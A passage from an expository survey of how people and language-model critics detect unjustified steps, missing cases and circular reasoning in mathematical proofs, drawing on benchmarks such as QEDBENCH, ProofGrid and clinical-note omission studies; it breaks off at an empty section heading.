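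In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Four experts with olympiad experience graded the solutions. The most common first error was flawed logic, a category that includes unjustified leaps. Many models dismissed critical steps as trivial, and OpenAI's o3-mini did this often, even when the whole proof depended on the step. Some models also worked out a few small cases and asserted without proof that the pattern continued.

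Their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven averaged 2.0 or less. In QEDBENCH, experts passed 86.4% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and 76.8% of GPT-5 Pro's, though its problems come from university courses, so the results are not directly comparable. The testing platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) has since added the 2026 olympiad, which a human expert and a jury of language models grade together.

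The four forms can overlap, since a step called trivial may also be a false lemma. A single instruction such as "check that every statement is correct" isn't enough to catch them all. It targets false lemmas and may expose a misused theorem, but it can't expose a true claim that lacks a proof.

### Human and model graders on university proofs

QEDBENCH compares how strictly people and models grade proofs on a larger scale. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems in ten subjects, from analysis to graph theory. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral-level training, spent over 1,000 hours grading them on a scale from 0 to 1. Where possible, two experts graded each problem and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

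The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, DeepSeek-V3 72.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1% and Llama 4 Maverick 90.2%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.2 Pro disagreed with the experts on many individual proofs, even though their overall pass rates were close to the experts'. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. These errors partly cancel out, so the small gap between its pass rate and the experts' understates how often they disagreed. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, the lowest share among the judges, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

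The judges were most lenient in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, some judges were harsher than the experts.

These figures cover every kind of flaw, so they don't show how much of the leniency involves unjustified steps. They also depend on the experts' own standards. In one proof, GPT-5 Pro relied on the standard textbook result that a group with 25 elements can have only two possible structures. An expert called this fact well known but non-trivial and gave the proof 0.75, a failing mark. The study's general grading scale reserves 0.75 for proofs with a small mistake and gives 0.9 to those that only fail to explain a fact. A model judge that passed this proof would have counted as lenient, although it would arguably have followed the scale more closely than the expert did.

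Some judges identified a fatal error but still gave the proof partial credit, which was sometimes substantial. One problem asks for a function that belongs to L^p but to no other L^q space. GPT-5.2 Pro explained that a proposed function belonged to L^q for every q below p, so the construction failed, but gave the proof 0.5. In another case, the solver's output was only the problem statement followed by a software error message. GPT-5.2 Pro noted that the submission had no mathematical argument but still gave it 0.5, while human graders gave it 0.

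This is a different failure from missing an error, because the critic described the problem accurately. It also doesn't affect the pass rates above, since 0.5 is a failing mark. But anyone who uses the scores to rank solutions would rank an error message above a genuine attempt that scored 0.25.

The grading procedure may explain part of this behaviour. QEDBENCH first asked each judge for a score alone, then showed it that score and asked for a justification. A judge may therefore have noticed the flaw only while explaining a score it could no longer change. The examples would be stronger evidence that judges knowingly forgive fatal flaws if the judges had written their criticism before scoring. Asking for a pass-or-fail verdict instead of a score produced the same pattern of leniency across judges, but that doesn't test whether the order of scoring and justification matters.

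### How much a proof may leave out

Mathematical proofs skip steps because deriving every line from the axioms would make them unreadably long. A critic that flagged every inference without a stated reason would reject nearly all of them, so it has to judge whether the intended reader could fill each gap easily and correctly.

Whether a proof can skip a step depends on the reader. Complex analysis has standard techniques for evaluating certain integrals, and QEDBENCH suggests that its experts let proofs skip familiar steps that some models required. On average, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored the complex analysis proofs 0.14 and 0.15 lower than the experts did. The models' stricter standard might have been right for a first course on the subject.

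Whether a step can be skipped also depends on what the problem is testing. A step that would be fine to skip in a research paper may be what an exercise is meant to test.

Grading rubrics can settle some of these questions in advance. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) lets models cite a theorem without proof if it is well known, which as a rule of thumb means it has a name and is famous enough for a Wikipedia page. A proof gets a zero if it cites a result from a research paper that wouldn't appear in school or early university courses. The instructions also tell models not to skip computations, and warn that the judge will treat a missing explanation as a sign that the model couldn't give one.

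A rubric can also be specific to one problem. The first problem of the 2025 olympiad involves writing nᵏ in base 2n, and a complete solution needs the fact that the result has at most k digits. This follows easily because nᵏ is less than (2n)ᵏ, and many readers would accept it without proof. But under Petrov and colleagues' grading scheme, a solution that doesn't prove it can't earn the last of the seven points.

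Clear rules have not been enough to make model graders reliable. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the grading schemes, a verified solution and an example of correct grading. Two of them, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, still often awarded points for incorrect or unjustified reasoning. For example, o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts gave them 0.9. The third grader, o4-mini, was closer to the experts overall, but it gave o1-pro 12.8 points, while the experts gave it 1.2.

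QEDBENCH tested whether a stricter rubric would help. Its expert rubric allows steps that a specialist would find trivial, while its stricter, course-specific rubric penalises advanced theorems used without derivation. Under the stricter rubric, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 34.4% of the proofs that experts had failed, down from 38.0%, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 72.1%, down from 74.8%. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67.

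The study concludes that judges are largely insensitive to rubrics and that better prompts offer diminishing returns. The experiment doesn't fully support this. The experts graded only with the expert rubric, so a judge that followed a stricter rubric perfectly should have agreed with them less. The small drop in average scores under the stricter rubric is better evidence. The average for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, for example, fell from 0.957 to 0.926. But a small drop could be correct if few of the proofs used a theorem that the stricter rubric penalises.

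### Demanding the missing justification

A critic can look specifically for unsupported claims and ask what justifies each one, instead of relying on a general rubric. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a simple program that does this. It first searches a proof for phrases that often accompany an unsupported claim, such as "well-known", "clearly" and "standard argument". It then shows each sentence containing such a phrase, with 300 characters of surrounding text, to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model flags the sentence only if the claim is non-trivial, the argument depends on it, and the visible text gives neither a proof nor a citation. These conditions are meant to avoid flagging the harmless gaps that every proof has.

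Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tried the program on eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three First Proof questions. A manual audit had found at least one important unsupported claim in every proof. The program flagged five sentences across four of the proofs, and all five were real problems. In the other four proofs, none of the telltale phrases appeared around the faulty claim. Most of those claims applied known results in settings where they didn't hold. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee estimate that a further check, comparing each theorem's conditions with the problem, would have caught three of the four, but they didn't build one.

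The perfect precision doesn't show how often the program would flag a sound proof, because all eight proofs were flawed. The short window of text could also cause false alarms when the proof of a claim appears a page earlier. Only one person carried out the audit, and eight proofs by one mid-range model are too few to estimate how common such claims are.

The same proofs show that checking citations wouldn't be enough. An automatic search matched 16 of their 22 citations to real papers, though some matches may have been spurious, and left six unresolved. The audit did not confirm that any citation was invented. Looking up sources can expose invented papers, a problem for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 2025 olympiad study, but it can't catch a false claim that has no citation.

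Wu and colleagues' formal checker requires the strictest justification of the methods described here and has the best results. It works because LogicGraph lists every permitted premise and uses only basic logical inferences. An ordinary mathematical proof relies on a large body of shared knowledge, which someone would have to state formally before the checker could be applied.

Another option is to have a model write out the missing steps so that someone can check them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* includes a task that removes steps from 200 algebraic proofs, marks each gap, and asks models to fill it or report that it can't be filled. The typical gap is 11 or 12 steps long. Claude Opus 4.1 filled one with 322 steps that were wrong and circular, so a step may be unjustified even when a model gives a long justification for it. Only seven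 of the gaps are impossible to fill, so a model that assumed every gap could be filled would be correct on 96.5% of them. The task therefore gives little indication of whether models can recognise an impossible one.

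## Missing cases and other omissions

A step with a missing premise is still on the page, so a critic can ask what supports it. A missing case may leave no line to question. Suppose a solution sets out to prove that n² + n + 1 is never divisible by 7. It correctly notes that the remainder of n² + n + 1 on division by 7 depends only on the remainder of n, and then works through these cases:

| Remainder of n | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
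|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of n² + n + 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The second row has no 0, so the solution concludes that 7 never divides n² + n + 1. All five calculations are right, but there are seven possible remainders on division by 7, and the solution omits 2 and 4. Both refute the claim, since the expression equals 7 for n = 2 and 21 for n = 4.

A critic could recheck the five calculations any number of times without noticing the omission. To find it, the critic has to list the remainders from 0 to 6 and compare them with the ones in the solution. In general, if R is the set of cases that need an argument and C is the set that the solution covers, an omission is any member of R that isn't in C. The critic can read C from the solution but has to work out R itself.

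In this example the critic can still catch the error by trying n = 2, because the conclusion is false. A proof that n² + 1 is never divisible by 7 has the same omission if it skips remainders 2 and 4, but its conclusion is true, so no counterexample can expose the gap.

### What olympiad solutions leave out

*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) classifies the errors in model-written solutions to 455 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists into six categories: proof by example, proposing a method without justifying it, inventing facts, circular reasoning, solution by trial and error, and serious calculation mistakes. The seven evaluators were former national olympiad medallists or had, or were studying for, a relevant doctorate. None of the five models solved more than 3.8% of the problems correctly. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so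 these success rates are out of date, but the classification is still useful.

Proof by example draws a general conclusion from a few instances. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41². A critic shouldn't reject every argument that works through particular values, though. Checking all seven remainders would have covered every case in the divisibility problem, because every whole number leaves one of them. The critic needs to look for the reason the checked cases cover all the others.

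In solution by trial and error, the solver finds an answer that works and stops there. Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of finding all functions f satisfying f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). The solver tries f(x) = kx, finds that it fits, and gives it as the answer. The answer is right, but the solver gives no argument that other functions fail, which is the hard part of the problem. Checking only the final answer can miss this kind of omission. On problems with a definite answer, o3-mini got 48.3% of the answers right, but only 14.3% of those solutions were fully correct.

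None of the six categories specifically covers missed boundary cases or the failure to prove that a bound is attained, both of which arise when a problem asks for a largest or smallest value. Suppose a problem asks for the greatest value of x³ − 3x for x from −2 to 3. A solver sets the derivative to zero, finds x = −1 and x = 1, computes the values 2 and −2, and answers 2 without checking the ends of the interval. The correct answer is 18, at x = 3.

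The earlier proof about x + 4/x never showed that the expression reaches its lower bound of 4. Its answer was right, but the same omission can lead to a wrong one. For example, x² and (x − 2)² are both at least 0, so their sum is at least 0. A solution that gives 0 as the least value of the sum is wrong because the two squares are zero at different values of x. The least value is 2, at x = 1.

### How often people and models notice

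In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared omissions with errors that a reader can point to. Each of their 400 scenarios had an image and a short description of a social situation. GPT-4V wrote chains of reasoning leading to a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. GPT-5.2 and two human annotators checked that these "clean" chains had no errors of the three types under study.

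The researchers then made flawed versions. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence to conflict with an earlier one. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the description supported.

Each of 800 people read one chain and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. Six models that accept images, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also looked for errors in the chains. In a further test with 50 chains of each type, a model answered the question five separate times for each chain. The figures are percentages of errors caught.

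| Error | People | Six models, one call each | Average over five calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4 | 30–68 | 28.4 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 70–94 | 100 |
| Hallucination | 66.3 | 50–88 | 95.6 |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the clean chains, so in some of the 39.4% they may not have identified the missing sentence.

In the repeated test, every call caught every contradiction, but five calls together caught only 42.0% of the omissions. Although Park and colleagues describe the detection of omissions as unstable, the model missed the other 58% on all five calls. If each call had an independent 28.4% chance of catching any given omission, five calls would have caught about 81% at least once. The model tended to miss omissions in the same chains each time, so repeating the call helped much less than the average rate would suggest.

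Changing the prompt helped more. A generic prompt caught 31% of omissions and a prompt based on the taxonomy of error types caught 79%, while both flagged 20% of clean chains. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions caught 90% but flagged 50% of clean chains. Park and colleagues conclude that targeted prompting catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Their figures support this only for the increase from 79% to 90%, since the larger increase, from 31% to 79%, did not raise the false alarm rate.

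The study is unclear about which prompt produced the six models' rates. Its main text names the taxonomy prompt, but its limitations section says the models got the same generic question as the people. If they did get the generic question, the 30–68% range probably understates what these models can do. Some misses may also be reasonable, because a reader could think the deleted sentence was too obvious to state.

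### Evidence from clinical notes

Whether a moral argument is missing a step is partly a matter of opinion. Clinical notes allow a firmer test, because the transcript of a consultation shows what a complete note could contain. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied notes of the kind that AI "scribes" draft from consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They took verified notes and removed, added or altered one fact. Their main test set has 293 notes with an omission, 202 with added or altered content, and 112 clean notes.

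Eight versions of a prompted critic each compared the note with the transcript. They differed in whether the critic also checked for missing information, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. One measure was how often the critic rated a flawed note below its clean counterpart, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

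Telling the critic to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. When the critic gave a single yes-or-no verdict, this instruction raised the share it flagged from 9.6% to 40.3% among notes with omissions and from 8.9% to 31.8% among clean notes.

These critics were allowed very little reasoning, and all used the same GPT-family model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with one of the same prompts, flagging 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of clean notes. It still scored much lower on omissions (0.683) than on added or altered content (0.961).

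Fox and colleagues draw on *AbsenceBench* (Fu et al., 2025) for an explanation. *AbsenceBench* gave models both an original document and an edited copy. The models detected inserted text well, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deleted text. Fu and colleagues attribute this to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates parts of a text to one another, because deleted text leaves nothing to attend to. Inserting a placeholder at each deletion recovered much of the loss, but a critic can't do this without already knowing where the omission is.

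Some studies have not found omissions harder to detect than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Fox and colleagues infer that the asymmetry may be specific to models, but the people in Park and colleagues' study also showed it, so expertise or the task may matter too. Fox and colleagues also cite Hussain and colleagues (2026), who found omissions easier to detect than hallucinations in a mental-health chatbot's replies, though their measure depends on how common each error is.

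### Turning absences into things to check

Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the critic check the note against a list of facts. One model call lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without access to the note. A second call removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. The critic then checks whether the note records each fact fully, partly or not at all, and another call rechecks the facts it judged absent. The procedure flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

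Separately, a prompt-search program produced a prompt that tells the critic to list the transcript's facts and check each one, all in a single call. That prompt worked well only when the model had a large reasoning budget. The table shows the percentage of notes flagged by both methods, by ordinary critics, and by a deliberately simple fact-checking method.

| Method | Notes with an omission | Clean notes |
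|---|---|---|
| One overall score, average of eight calls | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Yes-or-no verdict, eight calls | 42.3 | 32.1 |
| Unfiltered list of about 62 facts | 99.0 | 98.7 |
| Filtered list, separate verdict on each fact | 24.6 | 2.7 |
| List and check within one call | 36.9 | 6.2 |

The list accounted for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, a critic that gave one overall score reached 0.570 on the comparison of flawed and clean notes. Adding a fact list to its prompt raised this to 0.634, while a critic that gave a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list reached 0.786. More reasoning without a list raised the original critic's result from 0.570 to 0.670.

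Averaging the verdicts can also hide an omission, because a note missing one of about 38 facts has almost the same average coverage as a clean note. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while using the average caught 7.6%. The same applies to a proof by cases, where one missing case can invalidate the proof however well it handles the others.

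These results call for caution because the authors build evaluation tools commercially and designed both the multi-call procedure and the benchmark, which both rely on listing facts from transcripts. They respond to the charge of circularity by pointing out that the simple fact-checking method, with different prompts, separated flawed notes from clean ones about as well as the multi-call procedure. That supports listing facts as a general approach, even though the simple method's rule for flagging notes was useless.

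Results on notes from real products were also less clear. The multi-call procedure flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong. The single-call prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of the same two groups. Some of the apparent false alarms could be omissions that the audit missed.

Checking a text against a list of required facts does little to catch invented ones, because the text can include everything on the list and still contain inventions. The multi-call procedure's coverage score reached only 0.661 on added or altered content, well below the scores of ordinary critics. A critic therefore has to check what a text contains as well as what it omits.

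### How much harder omissions are to review

Fox and colleagues also cite *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which language models reviewed model-written lists of acceptable answers and caught inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. The researchers had planted the errors in the lists.

After subtracting false alarms, Chen and colleagues report detection rates of 0.30 for wrongly included items and 0.09 for omitted ones, a ratio of about three. That ratio is uncertain because the interval for omissions runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so the true rate could be zero. The result also comes from a single review set-up. It supports the claim that omissions are harder for models to review, but not a precise figure for how much harder.

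Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a reviewer can challenge a wrong item because it is written down, but can find a missing item only by working out what belongs on the list, which the list's author failed to do.

### Listing the requirements before reading

The same approach can be adapted to mathematical solutions.

1. Before reading the solution, write down what the problem requires. For the divisibility claim, this is an argument for each of the seven remainders. For a least value, it is a lower bound and a point where the expression reaches it. For a problem that asks for all solutions, it is a check that each proposed solution works and a proof that there are no others.

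2. Read the solution and find the lines that prove each item, or record that there are none. A mention isn't enough. If the solution to the divisibility problem had added "the other remainders are similar", it would have mentioned remainders 2 and 4 without proving anything about them.

3. Check whether a more general argument covers the items that seem to be missing. Someone checking a proof that n² + n is always even might list even n and odd n as the required cases. But the proof could simply observe that n² + n = n(n + 1), and that one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even. Rejecting it for not splitting into cases would be a false alarm.

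4. Search for a counterexample among the items that are still uncovered. In the divisibility problem, only remainders 2 and 4 are left, and n = 2 immediately gives 7. If the search finds nothing, the solution is still incomplete, even if its claim is true.

Writing the list first is meant to stop the critic from adopting the solution's division into cases. Someone who has just read five correct calculations may be less likely to ask whether there should be seven. This is plausible, but Fox and colleagues' results don't show that the order matters. Their multi-call procedure hides the note while making the list. Their single-call prompt includes the note throughout, yet it caught more omissions, with more false alarms.

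The clinical study supports the first two steps, listing and checking, but it doesn't test the search for counterexamples. None of these four studies measured the full procedure on mathematical proofs. Proofs may be harder because a critic usually has to infer the required cases from the problem, whereas the facts that belong on the list appear in a transcript.

Models can be poor at writing such lists. Chen and colleagues gave models short lists of words and asked them either to judge whether individual words fitted a rule, such as containing a double letter, or to write out all the words that did. In one family of models, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.60 for the smallest model to 0.77 for the largest when judging words, and from 0.26 to 0.48 when listing them. Even the larger models left out words that they could have recognised individually.

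This weakness largely disappears when a simple rule defines the list. The same models scored about 0.99 when they wrote the rule as a short program and a computer ran it. Giving GPT-5.1 time to reason also reduced the difference between its judging and listing scores from 0.259 to 0.008. For the divisibility problem, a critic could therefore have a program test every remainder from 0 to 6. Generating every possible arrangement of points in a geometry problem this way would be much harder, because there may be no simple rule that produces them.

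A list of requirements can also include unnecessary ones. When Chen and colleagues asked models to write tests for programs from written descriptions, the tests accepted only 19–42% of correct programs because the models had invented requirements. Discarding any set of tests that rejected a known correct program cut wrongful rejections to 5% or less, but left only 5–39% of the sets. Checking a list against a known correct proof could expose unnecessary requirements in the same way, but it wouldn't reveal missing ones, because a correct proof also passes an incomplete list.

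## Circular reasoning

An argument is circular if one of its claims ends up supporting itself. In the most direct form, a solution gives a claim as its own reason, as in "n is even because n is even". Hardly anyone writes that, but a solution can restate the conclusion in other words. "The function never takes the same value twice, because it is one-to-one" sounds like a reason, although both halves mean the same thing. A circle can also run through several steps:

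1. n is even because n + 2 is even.
2. n + 2 is even because n + 6 is even.
3. n + 6 is even because n is even.

Each "because" is valid, since adding or subtracting an even number never changes whether a number is even. But the three lines together prove nothing, and they would work just as well for n = 7.

A critic that checks only whether each claim follows from the ones it cites will pass all three lines because, in the earlier notation, P ⊢ S holds at every step. That strict check catches skipped steps, but it assumes P is true, so the critic also has to check what supports P.

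### A proof in which every step follows

Gautreau (2026), in *Que révèle l'activité de validation de démonstration circulaire sur la compréhension*, discusses a circular proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. In triangle ABC, AB = AC and segment AO bisects angle A. The proof lists three equalities: AB = AC, angle BAO = angle CAO, and angle ABO = angle ACO. Two triangles are congruent if they have an equal side between two equal angles, so triangles ABO and ACO are congruent. The proof then concludes that angles ABO and ACO are equal because they are matching angles, but it already assumed this in the third equality.

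That last equality is the claim itself, which the proof had already listed as a fact. The proof is easy to repair because the two triangles share the side AO. This gives them two equal sides with an equal angle between them, so they are congruent without the third fact.

Gautreau argues that the steps in circular proofs connect properly but prove a different statement, whereas Miyazaki and colleagues (2017) had argued that the fault lies in how the steps connect. In Gautreau's example, the steps prove that if a triangle is isosceles and its base angles are equal, then its base angles are equal. This has the form "A and B imply B", which is true whatever A and B are. A reader has to compare what the proof assumes with what the problem allows it to assume, because rechecking the inferences won't reveal the fault.

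Gautreau gave this proof to pupils aged 12 and 13 and describes a discussion among three of them. One saw within a minute that it was circular and said that there is no point in making a hammer if you need a hammer to make it. Another defended the proof for the full 40 minutes. All three had noticed that the last line matched the claim, and this match is also the easiest thing for a critic to check.

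### The limit of sin x / x

Unlike the triangle proof, a common calculus argument leaves half of its circular reasoning unwritten. The problem is to prove that sin x / x tends to 1 as x tends to 0. Both sin x and x tend to 0, so the solver uses L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces the top and bottom of the fraction with their derivatives. The new fraction is cos x / 1, which tends to 1.

The answer is right, but the solver has used the fact that the derivative of sin x is cos x. The usual proof of that fact starts from the definition of a derivative and expands sin(x + h):

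(sin(x + h) − sin x)/h = sin x · (cos h − 1)/h + cos x · (sin h)/h.

The right side tends to cos x only if (cos h − 1)/h tends to 0 and sin h / h tends to 1. The second limit is the one the solver set out to prove. Using L'Hôpital's rule to prove it is circular because the rule requires the derivative of sin x, which is derived from that same limit.

A critic can't find this circularity from the solution alone, because the solution doesn't include the proof of the derivative. The critic has to recall that proof and notice that it uses the solution's conclusion.

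The argument is not circular if the derivative of sin x is found without using the limit. Some courses define sin x as the infinite series x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …, and differentiating each term gives the series for cos x. L'Hôpital's rule is then valid, though unnecessary, because dividing the series by x gives the limit directly.

The verdict therefore depends on what the solver may assume. In a course that uses the limit to derive the derivative, the argument is circular as a proof of the limit. Later in the same course, once students may cite the derivative, it is an acceptable way to calculate the limit. A critic without this context should name the assumption in question instead of just marking the step wrong.

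### Searching for a circle

A graph can show how statements depend on each other, with a point for each statement and an arrow from each premise to the conclusion it supports. *Graph of Verification* (2025) models reasoning as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which no path along the arrows returns to its starting point, so no statement can support itself, directly or through others.

To check a solution this way, a critic can do the following:

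1. List the statements the problem gives, the facts the solver may cite, and the claims in the solution. Enter a claim only once, even if it appears in several places.
2. For each claim, record the statements it depends on and draw the arrows.
3. Mark the given statements and permitted facts as supported. Then mark any claim that has premises and whose premises are all marked. Repeat until there is nothing more to mark.
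4. If the final claim is still unmarked, trace its unmarked premises backwards. The trail will either reach a claim with no recorded support, which is a gap, or return to a claim it has already passed, which is a circle.

If a solution proves the same claim in two ways, one complete proof is enough to mark it, even if the other is circular.

In the triangle proof, the critic can mark AB = AC, which is given, and the equality of the two angles at A, which holds by construction. It can't mark the congruence or the equality of the base angles, because the proof uses each to establish the other. Tracing back from the conclusion leads to the congruence and then to the conclusion again.

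Steps 3 and 4 are routine for a computer. The hard part is building the right graph.

### How a graph can hide the circle

Several methods for extracting such graphs rule out cycles in advance. The prompt in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) tells a model to list only earlier steps as dependencies. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) uses GPT-5 mini to turn worked solutions into graphs and also forbids cycles, while *DAG-Math* (2025) assumes there are none. These choices may suit the studies' own purposes, but the resulting graphs can't be used to detect circularity. In the triangle proof, the first method couldn't record that the listed fact about the base angles depends on the later line that derives it, so the fact would look like a starting point and the graph would have no cycle.

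A critic can also miss a circle when the text leaves a dependency unstated. *DAG-Math* acknowledges that a dependency may be "latent" when a model gives a conclusion without its reasoning. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* uses a prompt that requires a confidence rating for each dependency, lower if the text only implies it, and leaves out any rated below 0.3. Omitting just one dependency can hide a circle, because the circle needs all of them. For sin x / x, the critic would have to add a dependency that the text doesn't imply.

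The same claim may also appear in different words, giving the graph two points where it should have one. *LCoT-GV* (2026) connects steps using models trained for natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A critic could use such a model to find pairs of claims that imply each other, but merging every such pair would make some correct proofs look circular. For example, when x is positive, (x − 2)² ≥ 0 and x + 4/x ≥ 4 imply each other, and the correct proof derives the second from the first.

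### Arguments that only look circular

Solvers often work backwards from what they want to prove, as in the earlier proof that x + 4/x is at least 4. That proof is valid when its steps are reversed, so the arrows in the graph should run from its last line to its first.

Some steps can't be reversed, such as the earlier one that squared −1 = 1 to get 1 = 1. The graph would have no arrow from 1 = 1 back to −1 = 1.

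Induction can also look circular. To prove that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, a solver assumes the formula for n = k and derives it for n = k + 1. A graph with one point for "the formula" would show the formula supporting itself. If each value of n has its own point, the case n = 5 depends on n = 4, and so on down to n = 1, which the solver checks directly. If the solver instead used the case k + 1 to prove the case k, the chain would run upwards forever and never reach a case that is supported independently.

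Some circular proofs are sound, and logicians have formal rules for identifying them. *Admissibility of Substitution Rule in Cyclic-Proof Systems* (2025) includes a looping proof that every natural number is even or odd. The loop is sound because it satisfies a "global trace condition". Roughly, following the loop forever would mean moving to smaller and smaller natural numbers without end, which is impossible. *Circular Induction* (2026) describes a system that adds a goal to the hypotheses for its own proof, but only in a "frozen" form that limits how the proof can use it. A critic that finds a cycle therefore also has to check whether each turn moves to a smaller case before rejecting the argument.

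### Proofs that state their dependencies

Extraction is much easier when every step has to name its premises. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* presents ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in simple formal notation. Many of them use NDL, a small language for logical proofs. The program that checks an NDL proof keeps a list, called the assumption base, of the formulas that hold at each point. A step that cites any other formula is a logic error, so a circular proof fails as soon as it uses its own conclusion. Temporarily assuming the conclusion would avoid the error, but the proof would then establish only that the conclusion implies itself.

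The study also counts how often models wrote "cycles" when filling gaps in algebraic proofs, a task where a model has to connect two expressions through a chain of equal ones. A cycle occurs when the chain returns to an earlier expression, as in a = b = c = b = d. This is not circular reasoning in the sense used here, because if every equality is correct, the chain still proves that a = d, just with unnecessary steps.

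Mistral's Magistral model wrote cycles in 64 of its 154 proofs, Llama-3.1-405B in 42 of 199, Claude Opus 4.1 in 16 of 138, and GPT-5 in 1 of 114. (The study's table lists those 138 proofs under the earlier Claude Opus 4.) Fifteen of the 24 models wrote none. The study treats cycles as duplication and notes that models that write longer proofs have more chances to repeat themselves. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) similarly uses the phrase for models that get stuck in repetitive loops.

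ProofGrid tests proof checking separately. One task has 300 proofs in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), half of them faulty. Models wrote most of these proofs, so many of the errors are natural. Another task has 200 algebraic proofs, about half with an inserted error. The table gives the percentage of proofs each model judged correctly and the percentage it also explained correctly. A full explanation has to identify the first error in a faulty proof and account for every step of a correct algebraic proof.

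| Model | Logic, verdict | Logic, with explanation | Algebra, verdict | Algebra, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 94 | 98 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 92 | 97 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94 | 92 | 99 | 71 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 86 | 95 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 65 | 74 | 25 |
| Magistral | 63 | 49 | 53 | 1 |

The best models can evidently check short proofs very well when each step names its premises. But the logic task has only three error categories (syntax, type and logic), and each error inserted in the algebra task is within a single step, so neither result shows how often the models would catch circular reasoning.

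The study also found that models often write faulty inferences that they reject when shown them in isolation. This suggests that showing a critic one step at a time could help it catch local errors. But doing so would make circular reasoning harder to find, because the critic could no longer check where the premises came from.

### Checking each step against the original premises

A theorem prover can check each step of an answer without assuming that earlier steps are true. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MATP, a method for checking answers to logic problems. GPT-4o translates the problem's premises, the proposed conclusion and each step of the answer into first-order logic, a formal language that can express statements about "all" and "some". Vampire, an automated theorem prover, then tries to prove each step and its negation from the original premises alone.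 MATP labels the step true, false or, if neither proof exists, unknown. Circular steps can't support one another in this check, so MATP labels them unknown unless the premises prove or disprove them.

MATP then checks whether the true steps form a proof. It goes through them in order and drops any step that the steps it has already kept imply. If the remaining steps together imply the correct verdict on the conclusion, MATP counts the answer as containing a valid proof.

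This procedure can still accept a circular answer. Suppose the premises are "Bob is smart" and "All smart things are green", and the whole answer is "Bob is green. Therefore, Bob is green." The first sentence follows from the premises, so MATP labels it true. It also implies the conclusion, so MATP finds a valid proof. MATP would then put the answer in the top category, along with complete proofs. Zheng, Li and colleagues suggest that future work build a graph of the steps. The graph could expose this kind of answer if it kept the link from the conclusion to itself.

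On 600 hand-labelled answers from ten models, MATP labelled steps much better than prompted critics did. Its F1 score, averaged over the three labels, was 94.3 and 91.2 on two sets of problems in simple, regular language and 84.4 on FOLIO, a set of problems written by people in more natural language. GPT-4o scored between 45.2 and 49.4, and DeepSeek-R1 between 37.6 and 61.3. Much of the difference arose because the prompted critics often rejected correct steps that required several inferences. They also confused "false" with "unknown".

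Translation is the main weakness. MATP failed to analyse 31.9% of the FOLIO answers, compared with about 1% in each of the other sets. It also needs the right answer in advance, because it retries the translation whenever Vampire's result for the conclusion doesn't match that answer, so it can't be used as it stands on unsolved problems. Translation does help with restated claims, because two wordings of a claim may become the same formula, and MATP removes repeated statements after translating them.

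### How often critics catch circularity

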